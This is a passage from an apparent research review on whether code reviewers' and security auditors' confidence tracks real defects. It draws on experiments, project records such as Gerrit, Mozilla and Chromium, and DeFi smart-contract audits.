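On the other hand, reviewers seem to have noticed which programs were hard. They were least confident about a collection of text-handling functions and also least likely to find the issues in it. Across the six programs, the estimated effects on confidence and on detection correlate at about 0.8. Six programs are too few to establish much. Reviewers might also have been less sure of longer programs, since the two with the lowest estimates on both measures were among the longest. Still, this resembles the NASA result, in which professionals could tell a good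 session from a bad one even though they overestimated both.

Other recent studies record confidence but don't compare it with known defects. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), software engineering students judged the output of an AI system in 962 interactions. When a student thought an output had minor flaws, their confidence was 0.43 points lower on a five-point scale than when they thought an output was perfect. The students judged 82% of the outputs perfect. Because these judgments were the students' own opinions, they show that students felt less sure when they noticed problems but don't measure the problems they overlooked.

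*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) is a survey of people who write code for research. Respondents with less than about four years of programming experience had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience had more confidence in themselves. Respondents were also more confident in their checks on code for visualisation than on code for debugging. This could be because a wrong chart is easier to notice, or because people examine charts less critically. The survey had no known defects to compare confidence against, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

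### Feeling that you understand the code

Reviewers might approve a change because they believe they understand it. Researchers can test that belief by asking questions about the code. For *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues showed 63 developers and students up to eight pieces of Java code each and collected 444 evaluations. Participants first said whether they understood the code, and those who said yes answered three questions about it. Someone who claims to understand a function but gets only one answer right has perceived understanding but little actual understanding.

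The researchers tested whether 121 measures of the code, its documentation and the developer's background could predict either kind of understanding. None correlated significantly with either kind. To show how readable code can still mislead, they give a four-line fragment that fetches a web cookie. The names are clear, but a developer who hasn't used the library may not know whether the call can fail or return nothing. Later researchers have treated developers' answers as better evidence than their claims to understand the code. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) uses a measure based on the answers as its standard for human understanding.

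People can sometimes judge their own understanding fairly well. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students rated how well they understood their code and answered 12 questions about it, mostly from memory. Their ratings correlated with their scores at about 0.58. Their ratings of how easily they could modify the code also predicted how well they later extended it, with a correlation of about 0.47.

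These correlations combine the two groups, so they may overstate how well the students judged their own understanding. Students who used the agent understood their code less well and generally reported this. They might have lowered their ratings because they knew they hadn't written the code, without any more precise sense of how well they understood it. A separate correlation for each group would help to show whether this happened.

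Even reviewers who could accurately judge their own understanding of the code could not tell from that whether it works. The students who used the agent wrote more accurate programs but understood them less, and the accuracy of a student's program barely predicted their comprehension score once the researchers controlled for background ability and the tool used. Students can test their understanding by trying to recall what a function does, but they have no similar way to notice a requirement they never considered.

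Ratings of how easy code is to understand can also shift for reasons unrelated to the code. In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022), students and professionals read one of two task descriptions, then rated how hard the code was to understand. The description suggesting that the code was hard led people to rate the same code as harder. The description's standardised effect on ratings (0.165) was about two-fifths that of the code's actual difficulty (0.418). A reassuring description of a change might therefore affect how well reviewers think they understand it, but the experiment did not measure whether people missed more defects.

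### Knowing which change is risky

Reviewers with several changes to read also have to decide which to check most carefully. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (2024), Yu, Cogo and colleagues gave each of 48 participants three changes to a widely used Java library. Participants ranked the changes by risk, then searched them for defects. The defects were real mistakes that the library's developers had later fixed. About half of the participants could see a tool called Gherald, which showed how experienced each change's author was and the history of the files and methods involved, including earlier bugs.

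The researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it agreed with the changes' actual defect density. People without the tool averaged 0.53, so they judged risk barely better than random ranking, which would average 0.5. People with the tool averaged 0.77. But the researchers had chosen changes for which the tool's assessment matched the actual defects, so anyone who copied it would have done well. The result shows that people use accurate information about risk, but not how much a less accurate tool would help.

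Participants with the tool also found more of the known defects, an average of 30% compared with 12% for those without it. Half of the participants with the tool found at least one defect, compared with 5 of the 22 without it. These results are encouraging but uncertain, because the researchers had planned for at least 106 participants and had fewer than half that many after excluding incomplete or unreliable responses.

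People who ranked the changes more accurately did not find noticeably more defects (correlation 0.07). Recognising that a change is risky may not help much if the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. Several of the defects involved unusual ways of writing numbers, and few participants found those, whether or not they used the tool.

Participants also rated how well they had understood the changes. These ratings correlated at 0.27 with the share of defects found, which was not statistically significant. The true relationship could be stronger, because Yu and colleagues had excluded people who said they hadn't fully understood the changes or the tasks, which left less variation in the ratings. The researchers did not ask how confident participants were in their reviews, so there is no way to know how many of the 30 people who found none of the known defects would have confidently approved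 the changes.

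## Confidence in security review experiments

Vulnerabilities are a harder test of a reviewer's confidence than ordinary bugs, because vulnerable code usually does what its author intended. It may work correctly for every ordinary user and fail only when an attacker sends input that no ordinary user would. To find the defect, the reviewer has to think of that input.

In one exercise from *API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018), a short piece of Java code changes a server's date by passing the user's input to the operating system as part of a command. Entering "10-12-2015" changes the date, but an attacker can enter "10-12-2015 && shutdown /s" to shut down the server as well. A reviewer who tests the code only with ordinary dates will see it work every time, because those tests don't trigger the flaw.

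Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) write in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* that a security bug needs both a fault and a route by which outside input can reach it. A reviewer may therefore see the fault but dismiss it because they haven't noticed the route. Security repairs are also harder to judge, because the new code has to block the attack and still work as intended. Papotti and colleagues cite a test in which an automated repair tool produced ten plausible patches. Four were correct, three blocked the attack but broke something else, and three left the vulnerability in place.

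### Experience and long lists of findings

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These let an attacker run code in another user's browser, trick a logged-in user's browser into sending a request, or slip commands into a database query (SQL injection). No developer found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably better, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

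Real and false reports might rise together because people differ in how sure they need to be before they report something. Suppose two equally skilled reviewers have the same suspicions, but one reports all of them and the other reports only what they can prove. The stricter reviewer's list will be shorter and contain fewer false reports, but it will also leave out some real vulnerabilities. A manager who sees only a short list can't tell whether the code was sound, the reviewer was weak or the standard of proof was high.

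Other experiments also give little support for relying on a reviewer's experience when a client can't measure their accuracy. *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code* (Brun, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 129 Python developers with those of the 109 Java developers whom Oliveira and colleagues had studied. On exercises like the one with the server date, professionals with many years of experience made mistakes as often as relative novices. Experience may still help, because the estimated effect of years of programming in the Java data was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large disadvantage. Years of programming also measure security expertise poorly, since someone can program for a decade without ever attacking a system.

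Even uninformative labels can influence reviewers. Papotti and colleagues asked 72 master's students to accept or reject patches from automated repair tools, then told them that some of the tools specialised in security, which was false for one group. Students then switched to patches from the supposedly specialised tools significantly more often, whether or not those patches were correct.

### Vulnerabilities that reviewers weren't looking for

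Many reviewers don't think about security unless someone asks them to. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about code review, most did not immediately mention security as a focus.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, mostly software practitioners, to review a change to a system for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security. For 80 of the reviewers, the change contained an SQL injection vulnerability, and 52 of them (65%) found it. The other 66 had a version in which an employee could buy a negative number of holiday days and receive money instead of paying. Only 14 of them (21%) found this vulnerability. Both vulnerabilities arose because the code did not check its input, but SQL injection is a textbook example.

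The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it this time. Most said they had needed a reminder to think about security. A few said they had noticed the problem the first time but left it out of their review because they were not sure it was real.

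The warning helped much less with the negative number of days. Only 7 of the 52 reviewers who had missed that vulnerability found it on the second attempt, so about two-thirds of those who had this version never found it. One common explanation was that they had found an ordinary bug and mistaken it for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug in both versions to check that people were taking the task seriously. Across the whole experiment, finding the ordinary bug was not significantly related to finding the vulnerability.

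*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) varied the instructions from the start. The researchers randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups, and all four reviewed the same 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It copied users' sensitive details into a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

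| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The researchers say the instructions made detection eight times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. Reviewers who focused on security found 54% of the vulnerabilities and the others found 12%, so the probability of detection was between four and five times as high.

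Because the assignment was random, the groups should have been about equally capable. Among reviewers asked to look for security problems, 46% found the logging flaw, so roughly 46% of the uninstructed group could have found it too, but only 3% did. By this estimate, more than nine in ten of the uninstructed reviewers who could have found the flaw missed it because they weren't looking for security problems. For the MD5 flaw, the figure is about two in three.

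This kind of miss is unlikely to make a reviewer feel unsure, unlike struggling with a passage they know they may have misunderstood. They checked the code for readability and found it readable. One uninstructed participant said they had been concentrating on structure and readability, and another said they would have assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Either could honestly have reported high confidence in the review, and a manager could have mistaken that for confidence that the code was secure. Braz and colleagues did not ask participants how confident they were, so this is an inference from what they missed and how they explained it.

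### What checklists added

Both checklists included items that pointed to the two vulnerabilities, but reviewers given a checklist did not do significantly better than reviewers asked only to focus on security. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, particularly for the MD5 flaw and the shorter checklist.

Of the 76 reviewers with a checklist, 32 thought it had helped. Some may have been right, since a few described going back to a line because an item mentioned it. But if the checklist had helped that many reviewers find something they would otherwise have missed, their groups should have found noticeably more than the group without one. Reviewers may have credited the checklist for vulnerabilities they would have found anyway. Completing a checklist could therefore make reviewers more confident that they have checked enough without much improving detection.

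A checklist also can't supply knowledge the reviewer lacks. One participant considered the choice of MD5 during the review and wrongly judged it a good one.

Specialists might do better. Before the experiment, the researchers tried the task on two security engineers with two and five years of professional security experience. Both found the two vulnerabilities. They read the code before reading the checklist, but they knew the review was about security. Two people are also too few to show how reliably specialists find such flaws.

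### Confidence on puzzles with hidden vulnerabilities

Some researchers have recorded confidence directly, but their participants solved short puzzles or judged code they had just written, rather than auditing a system.

Oliveira and colleagues gave each of 109 Java developers, 70 of them professionals, six puzzles written for the study. Each puzzle had a short piece of code and a multiple-choice question about what it would do. Four puzzles used a function with a "blindspot", a security risk that developers often overlook. The other two used functions safely. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about security. After each puzzle, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 10.

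Developers' odds of a correct answer were 56% lower on puzzles with a blindspot, but their average confidence was only 0.11 points lower, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The drop in accuracy came mainly from puzzles about reading and writing files and other data. Developers did about equally well with and without a blindspot on puzzles about encryption and text handling.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that confidence was not associated with the ability to detect blindspots, but their analysis doesn't establish this. They tested whether developers were less confident about puzzles with a blindspot, not whether they were more confident when they were right. Suppose that developers solved 60% of the ordinary puzzles and 40% of those with a blindspot, which would match the reported drop in odds, and that their confidence was one point higher when they were right than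 when they were wrong. Average confidence would then be only 0.2 points lower on the blindspot puzzles, and the data are compatible with a gap of that size. Confidence could therefore have been moderately informative even though the comparison found no association.

In the Python version, Brun and colleagues found that developers who thought a puzzle was harder, less clear or less familiar were no less likely to solve it. A puzzle's apparent simplicity was also an unreliable guide, as blindspots were most harmful in complex code in Java but in simple code in Python. One Python puzzle used the function "input", which appears only to read what the user types. In the old version of Python that the puzzle used, it also runs that text as code.

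*Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* (Ivory, Towse and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence predicted correct answers. The researchers gave 37 freelance programmers eight of the Python puzzles, six of which had a blindspot. In one analysis, each additional point of confidence on a ten-point scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.23. At that rate, if a programmer who rated their confidence 5 had a 40% chance of being right, one who rated it 9 would have about a 60% chance. That difference would help someone decide which answers to check, though about four in ten of the answers rated 9 would still be wrong.

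When the researchers analysed confidence together with ratings of difficulty, effort and familiarity, confidence no longer predicted success, and neither did the other three ratings. People who find a puzzle easy and familiar are usually also confident about it, so 37 people may be too few to separate the effects. The result for confidence alone could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested many possible predictors.

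Some of the programmers may also have had help. On a three-question reasoning test, 78% of them answered every question correctly, compared with 17% in the original research on the test. Ivory and colleagues suspect that some had asked a chatbot. If they also did this for the code puzzles, their confidence ratings may partly reflect how much they trusted the chatbot's answers.

The programmers also thought they were less likely than the average developer to introduce five common kinds of vulnerability. This could be overplacement, but the researchers had selected them from 126 applicants, so they may really have been better than average. Neither these self-ratings nor the programmers' security experience or training predicted how many vulnerabilities they noticed.

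### Developers who believed their code was secure

The clearest evidence of misplaced confidence about security comes from people judging their own work. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers each completed two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and one without AI. One task was to write code that connects securely to a server, and the other was to write code that lets an application read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission. The developers were told in advance that the researchers would check their code for security.

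After each task, the developers judged the soundness of their code by rating their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". Two researchers with security experience then independently checked every solution that worked, or needed only minor changes to work, against a list of known mistakes. They agreed with each other almost completely and found that none of these solutions was fully secure.

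| Task | AI assistant | Agreed it was secure | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server connection | Yes | 14 of 22 | 7 | 1 |
| Server connection | No | 17 of 22 | 2 | 3 |
| Gmail access | Yes | 17 of 22 | 3 | 2 |
| Gmail access | No | 14 of 22 | 3 | 5 |

Developers agreed that they had solved the task securely in 62 of 88 cases and disagreed in 11. Agreement was the same with and without Copilot, at 31 of 44 cases each. Developers who used Copilot were less likely to recognise that their code was insecure (3 cases, compared with 8 without it), but this difference was not statistically significant.

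Some of the confidence is hard to explain. Without Copilot, only 10 of the 22 developers got the Gmail task fully working, but 14 agreed that they had solved it securely. At least four developers therefore considered their solution secure even though it didn't fully work.

However, "fully secure" is a strict standard. A solution failed if it had even one of the listed mistakes, and a developer who agreed with the statement may have meant that the code was reasonably secure. But not all the mistakes were minor. None of the 44 server connections checked that the certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker with a certificate for another site could intercept the traffic.

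The experiment also can't show whether more confident developers wrote safer code, because every solution the researchers checked had failed and there were no secure ones to compare. The ratings show only that the developers were overconfident. Comparing each developer's rating with the number or severity of the mistakes in their code would have been more informative.

Many of the mistakes were omissions, which may be especially hard to feel unsure about because there is no strange line of code to reread and question. A program without a certificate check connects to the server just as it would with one, so a reviewer would have to know that the check should be there to notice that it is missing.

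These 44 developers knew that someone would assess security, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. One of them asked it to review the finished Gmail code, received several recommendations and ended the task without acting on them. The researchers later reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practice. It corrected an outdated or unspecified encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases, but added the missing certificate check in only 42%. On the Gmail task, it never mentioned three of the protections that all the solutions lacked. As with the human reviewers, a request to look for security problems helped most with the familiar ones. Copilot was running GPT-4o, and a current model would probably catch more.

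Outside auditors' confidence could be more reliable than that of these developers. Auditors usually know more about attacks and have no attachment to the code. They also look for vulnerabilities from the start, whereas the uninstructed reviewers missed so much mainly because they weren't looking for them. Auditors may still not know about a particular flaw, which is one of the reasons reviewers gave for missing the negative number of days even after a warning. Project records contain vulnerabilities that reviewers missed in real work, but the total number of vulnerabilities in those projects is unknown.

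None of these ratings are probabilities, so they can't show how well calibrated security professionals are. Measuring calibration requires probability estimates on questions with known answers, which Cooke's method also uses to weight experts. The questions would have to resemble the judgement the auditor will make, which is often whether any vulnerabilities remain, not just whether a reported one is real.

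## Approvals, perceived risk and later bugs in real projects

Software projects keep years of records showing who approved each change and which bugs appeared afterwards. The reviewers in these records were doing real work, often on code they knew well, unlike most participants in the experiments. But projects almost never ask reviewers how confident they are, so researchers have relied on substitutes such as votes, comments, and the labels developers gave to changes they considered risky.

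### What reviewers leave on record

The vote is the nearest thing to a confidence rating. In Gerrit, a popular review tool, reviewers score a change from −2 to +2. The sign shows whether the reviewer agrees with the change, and the number shows how confident they are, according to *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015). A +2 appears as "Looks good to me, approved".

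A reviewer's vote also depends on rank. In Qt, a toolkit for building applications, only senior team members can approve changes, so a +1 may mean that the reviewer had doubts or was confident but too junior to approve. Votes on released code vary too little to reveal much, because a change usually needs a positive vote to get into the product. Rejected changes never reach users, so nobody learns whether they would have caused bugs.

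Comments vary more, but a missing comment is hard to interpret. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SeRe*, used trained classifiers to search 373,824 GitHub reviews and identified 6,732 (1.8%) that raised a security concern. Reviewers who approve a change without mentioning security may have looked for vulnerabilities and found none, or may not have thought about security at all.

Gerrit doesn't record how long reviewers spend reading either, though experimenters can time this directly. McIntosh and colleagues counted a review as hasty if the change went from upload to approval at more than 200 lines per hour. A reviewer who left a change for three days and then read it in two minutes would not count as hasty.

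### Tracing a bug back to a review

To find out which reviews missed a bug, researchers often use a method called SZZ, after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. A program finds a change that fixed a reported bug, lists the lines that the fix deleted or altered, and looks up which earlier change last touched each line. It discards any changes made after the bug was reported and treats the rest as having introduced the bug. Researchers then count anyone who approved those changes as having missed it.

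SZZ sometimes identifies the wrong change as the source of a bug. If a developer tidies the spacing on a nearby line while fixing a bug, SZZ flags the last change to that line, even if that change was harmless. In *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues checked 429 of the changes that SZZ had flagged at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In 39 cases (9%), the fix had altered only formatting, comments or blank lines.

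The method can also miss the change that caused the bug. The original version ignores lines that a repair adds, so it finds nothing if the repair only inserts a missing check. This matters for security because many vulnerabilities are omissions, such as the missing certificate checks in the Copilot experiment.

Mozilla tells reviewers to approve a change if they believe it does no harm and has appropriate tests, so an approval is close to a judgement that the change is sound. Kononenko and colleagues found that 54% of 28,127 approvals in 2013 were for changes that later caused a bug. The true rate was probably lower, because Mozilla's records didn't distinguish bug reports from feature requests and the researchers treated every change as a bug fix. If a developer rewrote a line to add a requested feature, the reviewer who approved the original line could count as having missed a bug.

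Kononenko and colleagues cite two earlier studies of Mozilla, which put the share of defective changes at 30% and 42%. Yu and colleagues, who filtered their SZZ results and checked them by hand, counted 21% of changes to part of Qt as defective, and 9% of changes to the Java library in their experiment. Some of this variation is probably real, but some must come from differences in method. A reviewer who was 90% sure that each approved change was clean would look badly overconfident by the Mozilla figures but well calibrated by the Java library figure.

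### Developers who labelled their own changes

The closest field evidence on confidence comes from developers rating their own changes, not from reviewers. For a year from December 2009, a large company let developers mark each change they submitted as risky or not risky. Risky changes were those needing extra attention, such as careful review or more testing. *An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes* (Shihab, Hassan and colleagues, 2012) analysed over 7,000 of these labelled changes by more than 450 developers. The company's developers had matched bugs to the changes that caused them, so the results didn't depend on SZZ.

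Of the changes labelled not risky, 3.1% later introduced a bug. The researchers conclude that developers are good at recognising safe changes, but whether they are depends on the bug rate among changes labelled risky. The labels would be worthless if that rate were also 3.1% and very useful if it were 20%. The researchers could not publish the full counts for confidentiality reasons. They also chose not to test the risky labels, because those changes received extra scrutiny and developers might have altered them before they entered the product.

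Any company that acts on its reviewers' doubts will remove some of the bugs that would have shown those doubts were justified. Suppose that 20% of the changes labelled risky contain a bug at first, and that extra review catches 85% of those bugs. Only 3% of the risky changes would then cause trouble later, and the developers' warnings would look groundless because the extra review they prompted had caught most of the bugs.

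The labels were much less reliable for changes linked to other changes, for example by depending on code that a colleague had recently modified. Of the "not risky" changes that introduced a bug, 71% had such links, compared with 7% of those that did not introduce one. Together with the overall rate of 3.1%, these figures imply that the label was wrong about 23% of the time for linked changes and 1% of the time for the others. Developers may have understood their own changes well but not known enough about the surrounding code.

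Developers also differed in what they considered risky. Models built to predict an individual developer's labels improved precision over random guessing by 87%, while models built for whole teams improved it by only 37%. A "risky" label from someone who rarely uses it may therefore mean more than one from someone who uses it often.

The labels may also have reflected little more than the size of the change. The number of lines added was an important predictor of both a risky label and a later bug. If developers mainly labelled large changes as risky, the company could have counted lines instead of asking for labels. A better test of their judgement would be to compare changes of similar size and see whether those labelled not risky introduced fewer bugs.

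The size of a change is a reasonable guide to its risk. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (2019) tested ten beliefs about what makes code defect-prone against more than 300,000 changes in dozens of open-source projects. The data supported only two: that larger changes have more bugs, and that files have more bugs when their main contributor has written a smaller share of the lines.

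Software that predicts defects from a project's history can't easily replace developers' judgement. Yu and colleagues tried a leading tool, JITLine, on recent changes to Qt. About half of the changes it flagged were defective, but it flagged only 17% of all the defective changes.

### Votes that follow other votes

Gerrit reviewers can usually see earlier votes before casting their own, so several positive votes may be less reassuring than they look. Thongtanunam and Hassan (2021), in *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality*, studied 83,750 changes to Qt and OpenStack, a cloud computing platform. The likelihood of a positive vote was strongly associated with how much feedback earlier reviewers had given and with how often the reviewer had worked with the change's author.

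The proportion of reviewers who voted the same way as earlier reviewers was associated with how defect-prone a change was, but less strongly than the change's own characteristics and overall reviewing activity were. The researchers don't think teams should worry much about the association.

A second approval adds less assurance if it partly repeats the first. Two reviewers who each have a 40% chance of missing a bug will both miss it 16% of the time if they work independently, but 40% of the time if the second simply follows the first. The record will show two approvals in either case.

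### What Chromium's reviewers caught and missed

In 2014, researchers compared 159,254 code reviews from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, with 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files that more people had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of vulnerability fixes.

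Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied the related operating system Chromium OS. They compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a vulnerability with 374 in which reviewers approved code containing one. To find the missed vulnerabilities, they took 239 security defects that developers had later fixed and traced them back to the changes that introduced them. They used a version of the SZZ algorithm that also traces the lines on either side of any code a fix adds, then checked the results by hand.

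The two groups contained very different kinds of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parts running at once | 109 | 13 |
| Faulty calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 |
| Poor control of access | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

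Paul and colleagues suggest that reviewers catch flaws they can see in a few lines and miss those they could find only by running the program or understanding more of it. This fits the experiments in which many reviewers overlooked missing input checks.

However, these counts are not detection rates, because the researchers found caught and missed flaws in different ways. They found caught flaws by searching review comments for 105 words and phrases, including "strcpy", the name of a dangerous function, so the search was well suited to finding comments about such functions. They counted a missed flaw only if someone later reported it as a security defect. Reviewers may have approved other uses of dangerous functions that nobody has reported.

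The researchers also built a statistical model to distinguish reviews that caught a flaw from those that missed one. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.91, so it would score a random review that caught a flaw higher than a random review that missed one 91% of the time.

The AUC would probably be lower for new reviews, since the researchers calculated it on the same reviews they used to build the model. A manager also can't use the model to judge whether an approved change is vulnerable, because all 890 changes in the data were vulnerable.

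Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change touched many directories, and this factor mattered most. They were more likely to catch a flaw if the change was a bug fix, with odds about 4.6 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of catching it to 82%. They were also more likely to catch it when they had handled more of the file's earlier reviews, when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work, and when the review took longer.

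The number of reviewers made no significant difference, and people who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch a flaw. Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers may tire or rush, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to recognise vulnerabilities. These findings and the 2014 result suggest that familiarity with the file, or with earlier vulnerabilities, is a better reason to trust a reviewer than a long record of approvals. Neither study measured whether reviewers with that kind of experience were also more confident.

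### Why riskier code can have more reviewers

It would be a mistake to conclude from the Chromium results that adding reviewers makes code less secure. Teams often assign more people to code that they already consider dangerous. The following invented figures show how this can make helpful reviewers look harmful:

| Type of change | Later bugs with one reviewer | Later bugs with three reviewers |
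|---|---|---|
| Simple | 18 of 900 (2%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Risky | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) |

In this example, the extra reviewers halve the bug rate for both simple and risky changes. But changes with three reviewers have more than twice as many bugs overall, because most of those changes are risky.

Extra reviewers can also seem more useful than they are if small changes attract more reviewers because they are quick to read. Confidence has the same problem. Reviewers who feel sure only about easy changes will have a good record even if they can't tell a sound difficult change from a faulty one. Their confidence would still predict bugs, but it might add nothing to what the team already knew about the change.

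Researchers try to deal with this by including size, past bugs and similar factors in their models, but the results can depend heavily on which factors they choose. McIntosh and colleagues used such models for Qt and two smaller projects, counting the bugs that developers fixed in each component in the six months after a release. In Qt 5.0, reviewers had covered every change in 222 of the 254 components with such bugs. Full coverage therefore didn't guarantee that a component was free of bugs, but this doesn't mean review was useless, since reviewers had covered 98% of all changes to Qt 5.0.

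The researchers therefore looked at how actively people took part in the reviews. In Qt 5.0 and ITK, an image-analysis toolkit, components had more bugs when reviewers approved more changes without discussion. Other results were inconsistent. Hasty reviews were associated with more bugs in Qt 5.1 but fewer in ITK, perhaps because many of ITK's hasty reviews also had no discussion and the model could not separate the two effects.

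Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalysed the Qt data and added Google Chrome. Review measures added almost nothing to the explanation of later bugs. For Qt 5.0, the model explained 62% of the variation in later bugs with review measures and 61% without them. For Qt 5.1, the figures were 66% and 64%. When the researchers discussed this with McIntosh, he agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional ones such as size and past bugs.

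A further analysis found that reviewers tended to approve changes without discussion in files that had already had many bugs, and that those files went on to have more. This may explain why the original results had looked meaningful, as silent approval may have been a sign of buggy code without causing the bugs.

At Mozilla, missed bugs also depended much less on the reviewer than on the change. Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers with more experience missed fewer bugs and those with more review requests waiting missed more. But in their model for all of Mozilla, a tenfold increase in the size of a change raised the chance of a missed bug about eight times as much as a tenfold increase in reviewer experience lowered it. Together, the factors in that model explained only about 13% of the variation.

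The benefit of experience at Mozilla seems to conflict with the result from Chromium OS. One possible explanation is that most bugs aren't vulnerabilities, and experience may help more with ordinary bugs. The projects may also assign difficult changes differently.

At Mozilla, reviewers who wrote more comments were slightly more likely to have approved a change that later caused a bug, although changes that more people discussed had fewer bugs. Kononenko and colleagues suggest that reviewers might comment more when they are very concerned about a change. If so, their concern was partly justified, but their comments didn't remove all the bugs.

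### When better tools find bugs in approved code

All of these studies count a change as sound until someone finds a fault in it, and AI is making faults easier to find. If an AI audit finds a flaw in code that reviewers approved years ago, then those reviewers missed a bug in a change that researchers had counted as sound.

Discoveries like this can change how well calibrated past reviewers appear. Suppose reviewers approved 1,000 changes, each with 95% confidence that it was clean, and ordinary use exposed bugs in 40 of them. The reviewers would look well calibrated, with 96% of the changes apparently clean. If an AI audit then found bugs in 60 more changes, that figure would fall to 90%, and the same reviewers would look overconfident.

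Uneven searching could also distort comparisons between projects. If auditors use AI mainly on popular or security-critical software, reviewers of that software will seem to have missed more bugs than reviewers of obscure software that nobody has checked. Researchers could reduce this problem by running the same AI audit, with the same effort, on a random sample of approved changes. They would have to include both changes that reviewers felt sure about and changes they doubted, and collect confidence ratings at the time of approval, before the audit.

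## Security audits and certificates against later vulnerabilities

Project records show that someone approved a change, but seldom what they examined or how long they spent on it. Security auditors usually write down both, so researchers can compare audit reports with later attacks. Much of the evidence comes from decentralised finance (DeFi), where people lend and trade digital money through smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and move funds automatically. The code is usually public, and large thefts are hard to hide. However, most studies record only whether a project had an audit, not how sure the auditors were.

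### What an audit report asserts

An audit report normally identifies the version of the code the auditors read and anything they left out. In its report on an early version of the trading service Balancer, the security firm OpenZeppelin gave the version's identifier and said it had covered "all files in the /contracts/ directory with the exception of the Migration.sol file".

Many reports also rate each finding by severity, and some give the time spent. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) lists six weeks of effort and 21 issues, of which three were high severity, one medium, five low, ten informational and two undetermined. Zellic's *Euler* (2023) describes a two-day review with two informational findings. Zellic's auditors had far less time to find anything, so the lower count doesn't necessarily mean that the Euler code was much safer.

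An audit's severity ratings describe how serious the reported flaws are, not how likely it is that the auditors missed one. A financial audit ends in a standardised opinion on a company's accounts, but according to Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, a smart-contract audit has no standard equivalent. Its format doesn't call for an overall verdict or a probability that a serious flaw remains. In *Code Assessment of the EulerSwap Smart Contracts* (2025), ChainSecurity tells the client that the summary is meant "to support you in forming an opinion on their security risks". The report also has a separate section on its limitations.

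Auditors assess their findings but leave readers to judge whether the code is sound. Readers also can't easily compare findings across firms. *Do We Agree on What an Audit Is* (2026) examined 160 reports from 26 firms and found that auditors varied widely in how they defined scope, labelled severity and verified fixes.

### Audited and unaudited protocols

In *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) compared attacks on audited and unaudited protocols (financial services built from smart contracts). Attackers had hit 23 of 563 audited protocols (4.1%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.5%). The researchers concluded that an audit can cut the risk of attack by a factor of four, but called this a rough approximation.

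The comparison had no controls, so the audited protocols may have been safer for other reasons, such as having more careful developers. The timing is also a problem, because the researchers counted attacks up to April 2022 but took their list of audits from that June. An unaudited protocol that was attacked could count as audited if it then hired an auditor, but would stay unaudited if the attack put it out of business.

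Landsman and colleagues studied 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% had an audit before launch, and attackers hacked roughly 200. In the simplest analysis, audited protocols were more likely to be hacked. The researchers attribute this to selection, since teams with riskier and more complex protocols are more likely to hire auditors. Software teams similarly assign more reviewers to riskier code.

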